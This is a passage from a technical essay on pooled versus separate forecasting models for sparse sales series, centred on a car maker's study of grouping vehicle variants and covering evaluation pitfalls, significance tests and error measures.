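| Clusters based on curve shape (dynamic time warping) | 11,501 |
| No clusters | 11,510 |

The feature-based clusters almost halved the total bias, but this does not show that the forecasts for individual series improved. The clusters based on curve shape gave almost the same bias as no clustering, perhaps because they put nearly all the markets in one cluster.

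This comparison also used year 12, which the study later used to test its final method. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five image and language data sets to measure how much such reuse matters. Choosing a model's settings on the test data made its results look better than they were, but often only slightly. On four of the five data sets, choosing among three settings was enough to produce a detectable advantage. Tuning all the models on the test data hardly changed their rankings, but comparing a model tuned that way with one tuned on validation data was unfair.

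The car maker's study is closer to the unfair case. Only the selected pools included the market clusters, which had been checked on year 12, and the methods they were compared with had no such check. The advantage is probably small, because the market clusters were one of three groupings in the final method and Nahrendorf and colleagues describe the comparison as a robustness check. A forecaster can avoid the problem by running such checks on the validation years.

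### Ten candidate groupings

Nahrendorf and colleagues considered ten groupings. The company divides its range into a few broad product clusters, and these into product lines, so "product cluster" here is the company's label, not a cluster based on sales behaviour. Market maturity separates growing markets from mature ones. The last column gives each grouping's cost, calculated with the study's stated formula, 0.0002 × number of pools × (1 + imbalance). Imbalance is an index that is 0 when the observations are evenly spread and approaches 1 when they are very uneven.

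| Grouping | Pools | Average series per pool | Imbalance | Cost in the study | Cost by the stated formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 23 | 191 | 0.13 | 0.0148 | 0.0052 |
| Product cluster | 5 | 877 | 0.18 | 0.0092 | 0.0012 |
| Product line | 14 | 313 | 0.47 | 0.0243 | 0.0041 |
| Market and product cluster | 92 | 48 | 0.24 | 0.0487 | 0.0228 |
| Market maturity | 2 | 2,193 | 0.19 | 0.0083 | 0.0005 |
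| Fuel type | 3 | 1,462 | 0.63 | 0.0262 | 0.0010 |
| Body type | 8 | 548 | 0.31 | 0.0156 | 0.0021 |
| Market cluster | 5 | 877 | 0.41 | 0.0184 | 0.0014 |
| Market cluster and fuel type | 15 | 292 | 0.78 | 0.0368 | 0.0053 |
| Market cluster and body type | 40 | 110 | 0.53 | 0.0377 | 0.0122 |

The last two columns don't match, and rescaling wouldn't reconcile them, because the study's cost is twice the formula's for one grouping and 27 times for another. All ten of the study's costs are very close to 0.00043 times the number of pools plus 0.039 times the imbalance. The study gives three fuel-type models a higher cost than 23 market models, whereas the stated formula gives them a fifth of the cost. Anyone repeating the selection has to decide which version to use.

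The car maker ruled out some finer groupings before the selection began. Pooling by market and product line would have meant 391 pools, from 23 markets and 17 product lines. Each pool needs seven models, one direct model for each of the six months ahead and one recursive model, which makes 2,737 in all. The study also forecast nine quantiles, each with its own models, so the company would have had to train 24,633 models each time it retrained. With an average of 11 series per pool, the models would also have had little data to learn from. The count of 391 is doubtful, because the table above has 14 product lines and the data contain 412 series by market and product line, more than 17 lines in 23 markets could produce.

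The list of candidates omits a single pool for all series. The optimisation could choose separate forecasts or at least two pools, but not full pooling, which needs the fewest models.

### Which groupings the selection kept

Each loss in the optimisation was the RMSSE, averaged over direct and recursive models and twelve validation periods, minus the loss without pooling. Nahrendorf and colleagues solved the problem for ten values of the cost weight and chose 35, where the gain from adding groupings began to flatten. The table shows the solution.

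| Grouping | Series assigned to it | Average change in RMSSE |
|---|---|---|
| Body type | 114 | −0.33 |
| Market | 64 | −0.32 |
| Market cluster | 46 | −0.40 |
| Market maturity | 91 | −0.20 |

Costs had little influence on this result. At a weight of 35, the total cost of keeping the four groupings is 2.0, while the loss changes sum to −93.8.

The loss changes look large partly because they are measured against a naive forecast, which repeats the last value. The study describes this no-pooling option as local models and identifies it as a naive forecast in brackets. The choice between groupings is unaffected, since the same number is subtracted from a series' loss under each of them. But a good separate model would be harder to beat, which could change whether a series is better off without pooling. The difference may be small here, as ARIMA models fitted to each series had an RMSSE of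 0.539 in the test year and the naive forecast had 0.547.

A bigger problem is that the four rows cover only 315 of the 4,386 series. The text mentions five open pools, and the fifth may be the free no-pooling option. If the other 4,071 series were all assigned to it, pooling failed to beat a naive forecast for 93% of the series in the validation years, which is hard to reconcile with its good results in the test year. More probably, only 315 series had enough data in every validation period. In that case, the series with the longest histories determined the pools for all the rest, including new variants, which have the most to gain from broad pools.

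Nahrendorf and colleagues kept only body type, market and market cluster, the three groupings with the largest total improvement. They dropped market maturity, although it had the second-highest number of series and would have added only two pools. It was the broadest of the ten groupings, so some series apparently did best with a model close to full pooling.

### Accuracy for single variants

The final method averages six forecasts for each series, a direct and a recursive one from each of the three groupings. The study compared it with the M5 winner's approach, using fixed pools by market, by market and product cluster, and by product line. It also tested global LightGBM models trained on all series together, including a hybrid that has a separate model for each month ahead but uses the forecasts for earlier months as inputs. The global ensemble averages the direct, recursive and hybrid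 global models. The last column is the mean scaled pinball loss of the nine quantile forecasts.

| Method | RMSSE | WMAPE | Forecast bias | Quantile error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected pools | 0.418 | 69.5% | 50.0% | 0.128 |
| Fixed hierarchical pools | 0.469 | 65.4% | 34.8% | 0.134 |
| Global ensemble | 0.516 | 65.4% | 2.6% | 0.181 |
| Global hybrid | 0.478 | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.154 |
| Global recursive | 0.576 | 74.2% | −17.9% | 0.171 |
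| Global direct | 0.581 | 73.1% | −19.2% | 0.227 |
| Separate ARIMA models | 0.539 | 100.0% | −31.1% | 0.310 |
| Last value | 0.547 | 126.5% | −24.1% | 0.321 |

The selected pools had an RMSSE 11% below that of the fixed pools and 19% below that of the global ensemble. They needed far fewer models, with 36 pools instead of 129. They also gave the best quantile forecasts and did better than the fixed pools in significance tests.

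The fixed pools did better on the other two measures. A bias of 50% means that the selected pools' forecasts were, on average, half of actual orders, so a factory that built cars to those forecasts would be persistently short of them. If the study averaged WMAPE and bias over the series in the same way, forecasts that were too low account for about 60 of the selected pools' 69.5 percentage points of error, and forecasts that were too high for about 10. For the global ensemble, the split is almost even, at 34 and 31 points.

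The measures can disagree because RMSSE scales errors by past month-to-month changes and WMAPE scales them by orders in the test period. Suppose a variant's orders used to change by ten cars from month to month but have settled at three a month. A constant forecast of 1.5 cars a month has an RMSSE of 0.15, but a WMAPE and bias of 50%. The selection used RMSSE alone, so nothing in it discouraged low forecasts. A forecaster could add a penalty for bias to the loss, or estimate a correction factor on the validation years and apply it to the final forecasts.

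The global ensemble's small bias is partly luck, because the hybrid model's low forecasts happened to offset the high forecasts of the other two models. Averaging forecasts also averages their biases, and the average of −19.2%, −17.9% and 46.9% is 3.3%, close to the reported 2.6%.

The study also leaves unclear how much of the gain in RMSSE comes from the pools. The pooled methods average only direct and recursive models, and the study does not report a score for the same average of global models. The single hybrid global model scored 0.478, almost as good as the 129 fixed pools. The study lists only one set of LightGBM settings, so the global model was apparently no more complex than a model for one small pool. The study also did not test random pools, so the gain may come from having several models rather than from grouping similar series.

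### Differences between markets

The selected pools were the most accurate method in 65% of the markets, mostly stable ones with high sales. They improved RMSSE by 10.3% in mature markets but by only 3.7% in growing ones. The global ensembles were still more accurate in low-volume or fast-changing markets.

This fits the trade-off between similarity and amount of data, because a small country's model is trained on a few short series. In a fast-changing market, the market's own past sales are also a poor guide, and data from other markets may be more useful. Nahrendorf and colleagues recommend the pooled method for mature, high-volume markets and simpler global models elsewhere. A company whose main difficulty is sparse series would then use the pooled method only in the markets where it needs the least help.

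### Higher levels, whole cars and online visits

The study used the pooled methods only for single variants in single markets. For the brand as a whole, repeating the last value had the lowest RMSSE, 0.640, compared with 1.020 for the global ensemble. At the three levels in between, the global ensemble was best. For a product line in one market, for example, it scored 0.436, against 0.579 for the best statistical method. Nahrendorf and colleagues do not report what the pooled forecasts add up to at these higher levels. With a bias as large as 50%, the totals would probably be far too low.

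Slow-selling variants also cause a rounding problem. If ten variants each have a forecast of 0.4 cars a month, rounding gives zero for every one of them, although the company should expect to sell four cars in total. Nahrendorf and colleagues therefore developed a reconciliation method that searches for whole numbers that add up across the hierarchy and stay as close as possible to the original forecasts. In one of their examples, forecasts of 1.5 and 5.6 for two series and 8.7 for their total become 2, 6 and 8. They tested the method on ARIMA forecasts for the first half of the test year. At the lowest level of the hierarchy, a version that gave that level extra weight had a WMAPE of 54.5%, compared with 57.9% for rounding the individual forecasts and adding them up. They did not try the method on the pooled forecasts.

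Adding visits to the online configurator as an input lowered the WMAPE of the selected pools by 5.8 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the global direct model and 1.0 for the global recursive one. The visits mattered little for forecasts one month ahead, where the most important inputs included recent orders, dealer stock and the variable combining age and volume. They mattered more at six months, perhaps because people design a car online well before they order it.

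### Averaging over groupings

The optimisation assumes that each series will use the one grouping that suits it best, but the car maker's final method averages all three groupings for every series. The set of groupings that the optimisation picks may therefore not be the best set to average.

Averaging forecasts from different groupings works because their errors differ. *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting* cites an exact formula for this: the squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose the segment model forecasts three cars, the market model forecasts six, and the company sells five. The squared errors are 4 and 1, which average 2.5. The variance of the two forecasts is 2.25, so the average forecast of 4.5 has a squared error of 0.25. If the models had instead forecast two and four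 cars, the average squared error would be 5 and the variance 1, so the average forecast would have a squared error of 4. That is lower than the members' average of 5 but higher than the market model's 1.

Over many months, averaging two models' forecasts beats using the better model alone if their errors are not too closely correlated. If the segment model's mean squared error is 4 and the market model's is 5, the average of their forecasts has a mean squared error of 3.37 when the correlation between the errors is 0.5, and 4.26 when it is 0.9. Averaging beats the segment model when the correlation is below 0.78. A forecaster who plans to average should therefore prefer groupings that are each fairly accurate and differ from one another.

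By that standard, body type and market are a good pair, but market cluster adds less than it seems to. In the two markets that form their own clusters, the market and market-cluster models are trained on the same data, so the average effectively gives two thirds of the weight to that country's model and one third to the body-type model.

Choosing which groupings to average takes no extra training, because the forecaster already has the validation forecasts for every grouping. Ten groupings can form 1,023 different averages, and calculating the error of each is simple arithmetic. The forecaster can add the same penalty per grouping as before.

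*Ensembles of Localised Models* tested a middle course between using one grouping and averaging all of them. The method repeatedly assigns each series to the two models with the lowest validation errors for that series, retrains the models and averages their two forecasts. It usually beat a single unclustered model, but averaging over several complete clusterings beat it in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and data set. Averaging over clusterings with different numbers of clusters was also more accurate overall than averaging over clusterings that differed only in their random starting points. This fits the formula, because clusterings with different numbers of clusters differ more from one another.

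### Overfitting the validation data

If a forecaster compares enough groupings, some will do well on the validation months by luck. Suppose ten groupings all have a true RMSSE of 0.50 for a series, and each measured RMSSE has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest measured RMSSE will be 0.42 on average, an apparent improvement of 15% that will not recur.

The penalty per grouping is meant to guard against this, but it is easy to set too low. Suppose two groupings are equally good for every series, with independent measurement errors of 0.05. Letting each series use the one with the lower measured loss appears to improve its RMSSE by 0.028 on average. Over 315 series that adds up to 8.9, while the car maker's penalty for one more grouping was mostly between 0.3 and 1.7, so the optimisation would keep the useless second grouping. In practice the two errors are strongly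 correlated, because both come from the same months, but even at a correlation of 0.9 the total apparent gain is 2.8. The gain from chance also grows with the number of series, so a penalty that is adequate for 300 series is far too low for 4,000.

One solution is to choose each series' grouping on some validation periods and measure the gain on others, where a chance advantage disappears. Another is to choose one set of groupings for the whole company and average their forecasts, as the car maker did. If the errors are independent, a measurement error of 0.05 for one series shrinks to about 0.003 in the mean of 315 series, so the company-wide choice is much less likely to be due to chance.

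Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often such choices go wrong. They re-analysed seven published collections of experiments on tuning machine-learning models, leaving out the runs where tuning had hardly helped. In about 60% of the remaining runs, the setting with the lowest validation error did at least as well on new data as every setting that had led earlier in the search. In about 10%, it did worse than the first setting tried. The problem was more serious with small data sets. They also describe an earlier study in which holding back extra data just for the final selection made results worse, because it left less data for everything else. A company with two or three years of monthly sales faces the same difficulty, so it should keep the list of candidate groupings short and include only those with a plausible reason to help.

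### Falling back on one shared model

The car maker's results for small and fast-changing markets suggest using the safeguard of Ma and colleagues, which returns a cluster's series to the global model when the cluster's own model does not help. Their method also adds a small penalty for each additional cluster. They make every choice using the validation data and then look at the test data only once.

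Their second data set, covering lane occupancy on Bay Area freeways over 440 days, shows that the safeguard can fail. With three clusters formed by forecast accuracy, the squared error was 9% lower than the global model's ten minutes ahead but 12% higher an hour ahead, and the safeguard switched no days back to the global model. With two random clusters, it switched half of the days back, but the error an hour ahead was still 20% higher. The safeguard compares errors only one step ahead, so it cannot detect a model whose forecasts get worse further ahead. With seven clusters, the number that did best on the validation data, the error was 17% lower at ten minutes and 25% lower at an hour.

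A car maker that plans production six months ahead should therefore compare the global and pooled models on errors over all six months. It should compare them for whole markets or segments, since a single variant's few validation months are too noisy to show which model is better. Ma and colleagues add that the method depends on the validation period resembling the future, which is doubtful if the period includes a launch, a facelift or a change in car tax.

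## Testing whether pooling helped

Pooled forecasts can beat a company's existing ones for reasons other than pooling, such as a better algorithm, extra inputs or a lucky test period. To isolate the effect of pooling, the forecaster trains the same kind of model with different degrees of pooling and compares the errors over several past periods.

### Versions of the model

The table lists six versions. The right-hand column explains what it means if a version has a lower error than the one above it.

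| Version | Meaning of a lower error than the row above |
|---|---|
| Simple benchmark, such as each series' average or a forecast of zero | – |
| Separate model for each series | The algorithm finds patterns that the benchmark misses |
| One model for all series, without labels | Sharing data helps |
| One model for all series, with segment, country or cluster as inputs | The labels carry useful information |
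| One model for each random pool | Having several models helps, whichever series they cover |
| One model for each segment, country or cluster | Grouping similar series helps |

The grouped models should also beat the single model with labels, which uses the same information and is cheaper to run.

All versions need the same inputs, loss function and tuning effort. Results can also depend on random choices made during training, so Damato and colleagues trained each shared model ten times. LightGBM and Autoformer, a large neural network, varied widely from run to run, so the result of a single run of either would have depended largely on chance. The comparison is simpler for a shrinkage model, because the forecaster can turn off the shrinkage and leave everything else unchanged, as Bai and Chu did.

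### Test periods and groups of series

With 36 months of history and a six-month horizon, the forecaster can make forecasts from each month from 24 to 30, which gives seven origins. At each origin, every step, including clustering and scaling, should use only data from months before the forecast period.

The test should update the models as often as the company will in practice. On the Walmart data, updating Bai and Chu's EBB model every week lowered its quantile error by 11% compared with forecasting the whole test period from one origin.

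The test should include every product on sale at the forecast origin, even those with only a few months of history. A rule such as "at least two years of data" removes the series that pooling should help most.

The forecaster then splits the results by share of zero periods, sales volume and time since launch, all calculated using only data from before the forecast origin. If the share of zeros also includes the test period, series with no sales in that period are more likely to fall into the sparse group, making a forecast of zero look better there than it should.

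An average can hide losses on most series, as it did in Pesaran and colleagues' inflation data. Reporting the share of series that improved and the change for the worst-affected tenth helps reveal such losses.

The measured error also depends on how the forecaster averages percentage errors. Suppose the forecast is 90 hatchbacks and four estates, and actual sales are 100 and two. The errors are 10% and 100%, which average 55%, but the total error is 12 cars out of 102, or 12%. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a pharmaceutical forecasting system, specifies both figures, because the average describes a typical series and the total gives more weight to series with higher sales.

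### Gains that could be luck

Six-month forecasts made in successive months share five of their six months, so one unusual month affects several results. If the monthly differences between two models' errors are independent, forecasts made in twelve successive months contain only as much information as 2.4 separate tests. A significance test that ignores the overlap would then produce a test statistic about 2.2 times too large.

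The Diebold-Mariano test can allow for the overlap. For each origin, the forecaster calculates d, the pooled model's error minus the separate model's, averaged over all series. The test divides the mean of d by its standard error, whose square is approximately

[γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁)]/n,

where n is the number of monthly origins, h is the horizon in months, γ₀ is the variance of d, and γₖ is the covariance between values of d that lie k origins apart.

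With few origins, the result is still too optimistic. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed a correction in 1997 that multiplies the statistic by

√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n)/n].

For a six-month horizon, this factor is 0.77 with 24 origins, 0.54 with 12 and 0.20 with 7, the number of origins in the car maker's test year. With 7 origins, the test would detect only very large differences.

A test across series, which compares the two models' errors series by series, has far more observations but usually assumes that the series are independent. If the error differences for any two of 3,000 series have a correlation of 0.01, the 3,000 series provide about as much information as 97 independent ones. Averaging the differences over series before the test avoids this problem.

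A forecaster who compares many groupings will find some significant differences by chance. Holm's method corrects for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. Bai and Chu used it in tests across series to compare EBB with a strong model that fits a separate Gaussian process to each series. EBB was significantly better on two of five data sets, by 1.6% and 3.0%, and significantly worse on one, by 2.9%. The differences on the other two, 0.05% and 0.5%, could be due to chance.

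### How the error measure can decide the winner

Suppose an item sells 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5 units in five months. The table gives the errors of three constant forecasts. The last row uses Damato and colleagues' definition of quantile loss, which multiplies each unit of shortfall by 1.8 and each unit of excess by 0.2.

| Measure | Forecast of 0 | Forecast of 1 | Forecast of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 1.0 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
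| Mean squared error | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Quantile loss at 90% | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Absolute error is lowest when the forecast is the median, which is 0, and squared error is lowest when it is the mean, which is 1. The quantile loss is lowest when the forecast is the 90% quantile, which is 5, the smallest level that sales stay at or below at least 90% of the time.

When most periods have no sales, a forecast of zero often has the lowest absolute error, as *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations* (2022) points out. Bai and Chu found this on three of their five data sets. In the simulations in *Foundation or Formula?*, a forecast of zero had a MASE between 0.67 and 0.72. The median forecast of TimesFM-3 scored between 0.68 and 0.78, which was higher than the zero forecast at every length of history.

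Absolute error can also make a good pool look bad. Bai and Chu simulated series from known groups and compared a model that used the true groups with one that pooled all the series together. Using the true groups raised the probability that the model gave to actual sales in all six settings, and reduced the error in the typical size of a sale by 1% to 18%. But it also raised the mean absolute error in all six, by 0.2% to 3.3%.

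For these reasons, *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) recommends squared error for training models and choosing between them when series have many zeros. The forecaster should also check bias, since the car maker's selected pools had the lowest RMSSE even though their forecasts averaged half of actual orders. Bias should be checked separately for each series and each month ahead, because opposite errors can cancel in the total.

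### Scoring forecasts for stock decisions

A company that holds stock needs to know how high demand might go while the stock has to last. If running one unit short costs nine times as much as having one unit left over, the cheapest stock level is the 90% quantile of demand, because 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. The quantile loss at 90% weights shortages and leftovers in the same ratio, so it ranks forecasts by the cost of stocking to them. If a shortage costs only four times as much as a leftover, the right quantile is 80%.

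The forecaster should score the quantile for the whole period that the stock must cover, not for each month. Suppose a spare part sells in 8% of months and takes six months to reorder. The 90% quantile for each month is zero, so the six monthly quantiles add up to zero. But the chance of at least one sale in six months is 1 − 0.92⁶, or 39%, so the 90% quantile for the whole period is above zero.

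Scoring single periods can also hide differences between models. On the Royal Air Force parts, where nearly all series sell rarely, a forecast of zero for every quantile scored slightly better than EBB over quantiles up to 90% and worse only at 95% and above.

*Accuracy Is Not Service* gives an example of a less accurate forecast leading to better service. It compares two ways of preparing sales histories for Chronos, Amazon's pretrained model. Actual demand over the reordering period was about 8.8 units. The mean forecast was 6.5 with the standard preparation and 8.9 with a version centred on the periods with sales. The second version had the worse MASE, 0.955 against 0.834, but with a 90% service target, it raised the estimated share of demand met from stock from 78% to 92%. Another method forecast much more, 18.2 units on average, but met only 88% of demand.

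Forecasters can also measure periods in stock, which adds up the errors over time as real stock does. In the five-month example, a forecast of 1 builds up a stock of 1, 2, 3 and then 4 units, for a total of ten unit-months. A fifth unit arrives in the last month, and the sale of 5 uses up all the stock. A forecast of 0 leaves the company five units short in the last month, and the shortage continues until something corrects it.

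For production plans and budgets, the mean is usually the better forecast because means add up across products, so squared error and bias are the right measures.

### Separate and shared models on sparse series

Two student theses reached different conclusions about whether shared models suit sparse series.

Otero Salamanca and Ásbergsdóttir (2025), in *Enhancing Supply Chain Forecasting with Machine Learning*, forecast monthly orders for four products of an industrial company. They trained LightGBM and XGBoost, another boosted-tree program, on each product separately, on clusters of similar products and on all the selected products together. The table gives the root mean squared error in units.

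| Product and volume | LightGBM: separate | Clusters | One for all | XGBoost: separate | Clusters | One for all | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, low | 1.73 | 2.27 | 1.87 | 2.08 | 2.00 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| 2, low | 2.27 | 1.83 | 2.20 | 1.68 | 2.48 | 2.42 | 10.12 |
| 3, medium | 2.94 | 2.16 | 2.55 | 3.16 | 2.89 | 3.08 | 2.74 |
| 4, high | 27.85 | 17.37 | 12.35 | 30.68 | 15.92 | 15.43 | 35.38 |

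They conclude that separate models tend to do better for low-demand products and shared models for high-demand ones. They base this on the best model for each product, but the results depend on the algorithm. For product 1, the separate model beat the shared one with LightGBM and lost with XGBoost, and for product 2 the reverse was true. When both models used the same algorithm, separate models won two of the four comparisons for low-demand products.

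The test was also very small, with only one forecast origin. The published errors are all multiples of one sixth, so it almost certainly covered six months with whole-number forecasts. For product 1, the total squared error was 18 for the winner and 21 for the shared LightGBM model. An error of 2 instead of 1 in a single month can produce that gap. The models were also tuned by ordinary four-fold cross-validation, which can train a model on later months than the ones used to validate it.

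Mścisz (2026), in *Comparing local and global forecasting models on highly intermittent time series*, used a much larger data set of 1,200 weekly series from a label manufacturer, in which 91% of weeks on average had no shipments. He forecast three successive 13-week periods, retraining the models before each. The table gives average results. The WRMSSE here weights each series by volume at a single level, while MASE counts all series equally. The last column compares each series' total forecast over 13 weeks with its total sales, so a forecast of zero always scores 1.

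| Method | WRMSSE | MASE | Error in 13-week totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of zero | 0.247 | 0.140 | 1.00 |
| LightGBM, one for all | 0.259 | 0.281 | 0.77 |
| TSB | 0.283 | 0.282 | 1.06 |
| LightGBM, one per series | 0.362 | 0.339 | 1.36 |
| Historical average | 0.419 | 0.745 | 2.63 |
| Croston's method | 0.620 | 13.57 | 7.52 |

The shared LightGBM model had a 29% lower WRMSSE than the separate LightGBM models and did better in all three periods. Its WRMSSE was 9% lower than that of TSB, the best separate method. On measures that count all series equally, its lead over TSB narrowed to 0.4% for MASE and 7% for a measure that divides each series' error by its past sales. The separate LightGBM models were at a disadvantage because one of their inputs was sales 52 weeks earlier. The series had only 53 to 87 weeks of training data before the first test period, so each had between one and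 35 weeks with complete inputs.

On average, no method beat a forecast of zero on the weekly measures, which penalise a forecast twice if it puts a sale in the wrong week. For a typical shipment of 26,000 labels, a forecast of the right size but one week early has a total absolute error of 52,000, compared with 26,000 for a forecast of zero. Over 13-week totals, where timing matters less, only the shared LightGBM model beat zero in every period.

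Mścisz's choice of series probably also favoured the forecast of zero. To use the same series in every test, he kept only the 1,200 of 2,386 that had first shipped at least 92 weeks before the end of the data. That left out all the newer products and kept many that had stopped selling, as 722 of the 1,200 sold nothing in any test period. Mścisz also reports that the shared model's gain came from series with under 90% zeros, but he calculated that percentage over the whole record, including the test weeks.

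The theses disagree partly because "sparse" means something different in each. The low-demand products in the first sold only a few units a month, but apparently sold in every test month, since their percentage errors would otherwise be undefined. Their records covered six to ten years, long enough to train a separate model for each product. The label series in the second had short histories and were mostly zeros, which favours pooling.

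Larger comparisons also give mixed results. Damato and colleagues found that small shared neural networks generally forecast the 80%, 90% and 95% quantiles better than separate models did. On squared error, separate methods beat one of the two best shared networks on three of five data sets. On the Royal Air Force parts, using each series' past distribution as its forecast gave the best squared error and the best 80% and 90% quantiles. Mścisz reports that Spiliotis and colleagues (2022) found shared tree models did worse than separate ones on 3,300 daily series from a Greek retailer, but only 710 of those series were intermittent or lumpy.

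The type of shared model also matters. Bai and Chu compared EBB with DeepAR, updating the forecasts throughout the test. EBB had a 7.8% lower quantile error on the Royal Air Force parts, where it gave an item's own history a median weight of only 11% in estimating the item's chance of a sale. On the Walmart series, where that weight was 93%, DeepAR was 9% to 18% better, depending on whether EBB's quantiles were recalibrated. Very sparse series may therefore benefit from sharing a few simple parameters but not from a large shared network.

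### How failures show up

An acceptable average error can hide several kinds of failure.

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The pool always misses unusual items in the same direction | A series' errors add up to more than chance allows, while the pool's total bias is near zero |
| Large series dominate training | Slow sellers do worse than with a simple benchmark, or their forecasts hardly differ from one another |
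| A tiny pool overfits | The error is much higher in the test months than in the training months, and forecasts change with the random seed |
| Cluster membership changes at each refit | Forecasts jump although sales have not |
| Cluster features include future data | The gain disappears when the forecaster recalculates the clusters at each origin |
| The data record stock-outs as zero demand | Forecasts dip in the same month a year later, even for products that were in stock |

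To find unusual items, the forecaster can add up each series' errors over a year. If a variant's forecasts total 16 cars and it sells six, the difference is ten, which is 2.5 times the standard error of √16 = 4 for Poisson sales. By chance alone, about 37 of 3,000 series would miss by at least 2.5 standard errors in either direction. If several hundred do, the pool is too broad or the shrinkage too strong.

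Mścisz's thesis contains an extreme case of a shared model failing to distinguish between series. Before the first test period, his DeepAR model forecast between 12.58 and 12.66 labels a week for every product, including those that shipped hundreds of thousands. Average demand was 1,428 a week over the three test periods. The model still came second on WRMSSE because its forecasts were close to zero. Counting distinct forecasts would have revealed the problem.

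Damato and colleagues keep large series from dominating training by dividing each series' history by the mean of its non-zero sales before passing it to a neural network. Dividing by the mean of all periods would inflate the few sales in sparse series, because that mean can be far below one. Their LightGBM software did not allow this scaling, which may be one reason its results were unstable.

Clustering with data from the test period can make worthless clusters look useful. Suppose all of a company's variants have the same true average of four sales a month, and the forecaster splits them into two clusters by average sales over 24 months, including the final six months used for testing. Variants that sold well in the test months by chance tend to fall in the high cluster, so using cluster averages appears to reduce the monthly squared error by about 2.7%. With clusters based only on the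 first 18 months, the error rises by 3.5%.

If the clusters change between refits, the forecaster can keep each series in its old cluster unless the new one gives clearly lower errors on past months.

Pooling can spread the effect of a stock-out to products that were never out of stock. Suppose ten variants each sell four cars a month and share a seasonal pattern, and three of them are unavailable throughout June. The recorded total for June is 28 instead of 40, so forecasts for the next June are nearly 30% too low for all ten.

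Treating those months as missing solves this if the company records when products were unavailable. Otero Salamanca and Ásbergsdóttir used customers' requested delivery dates instead of shipment dates, so a late delivery still counted in the requested month. This misses customers who saw that a product was unavailable and never ordered it.
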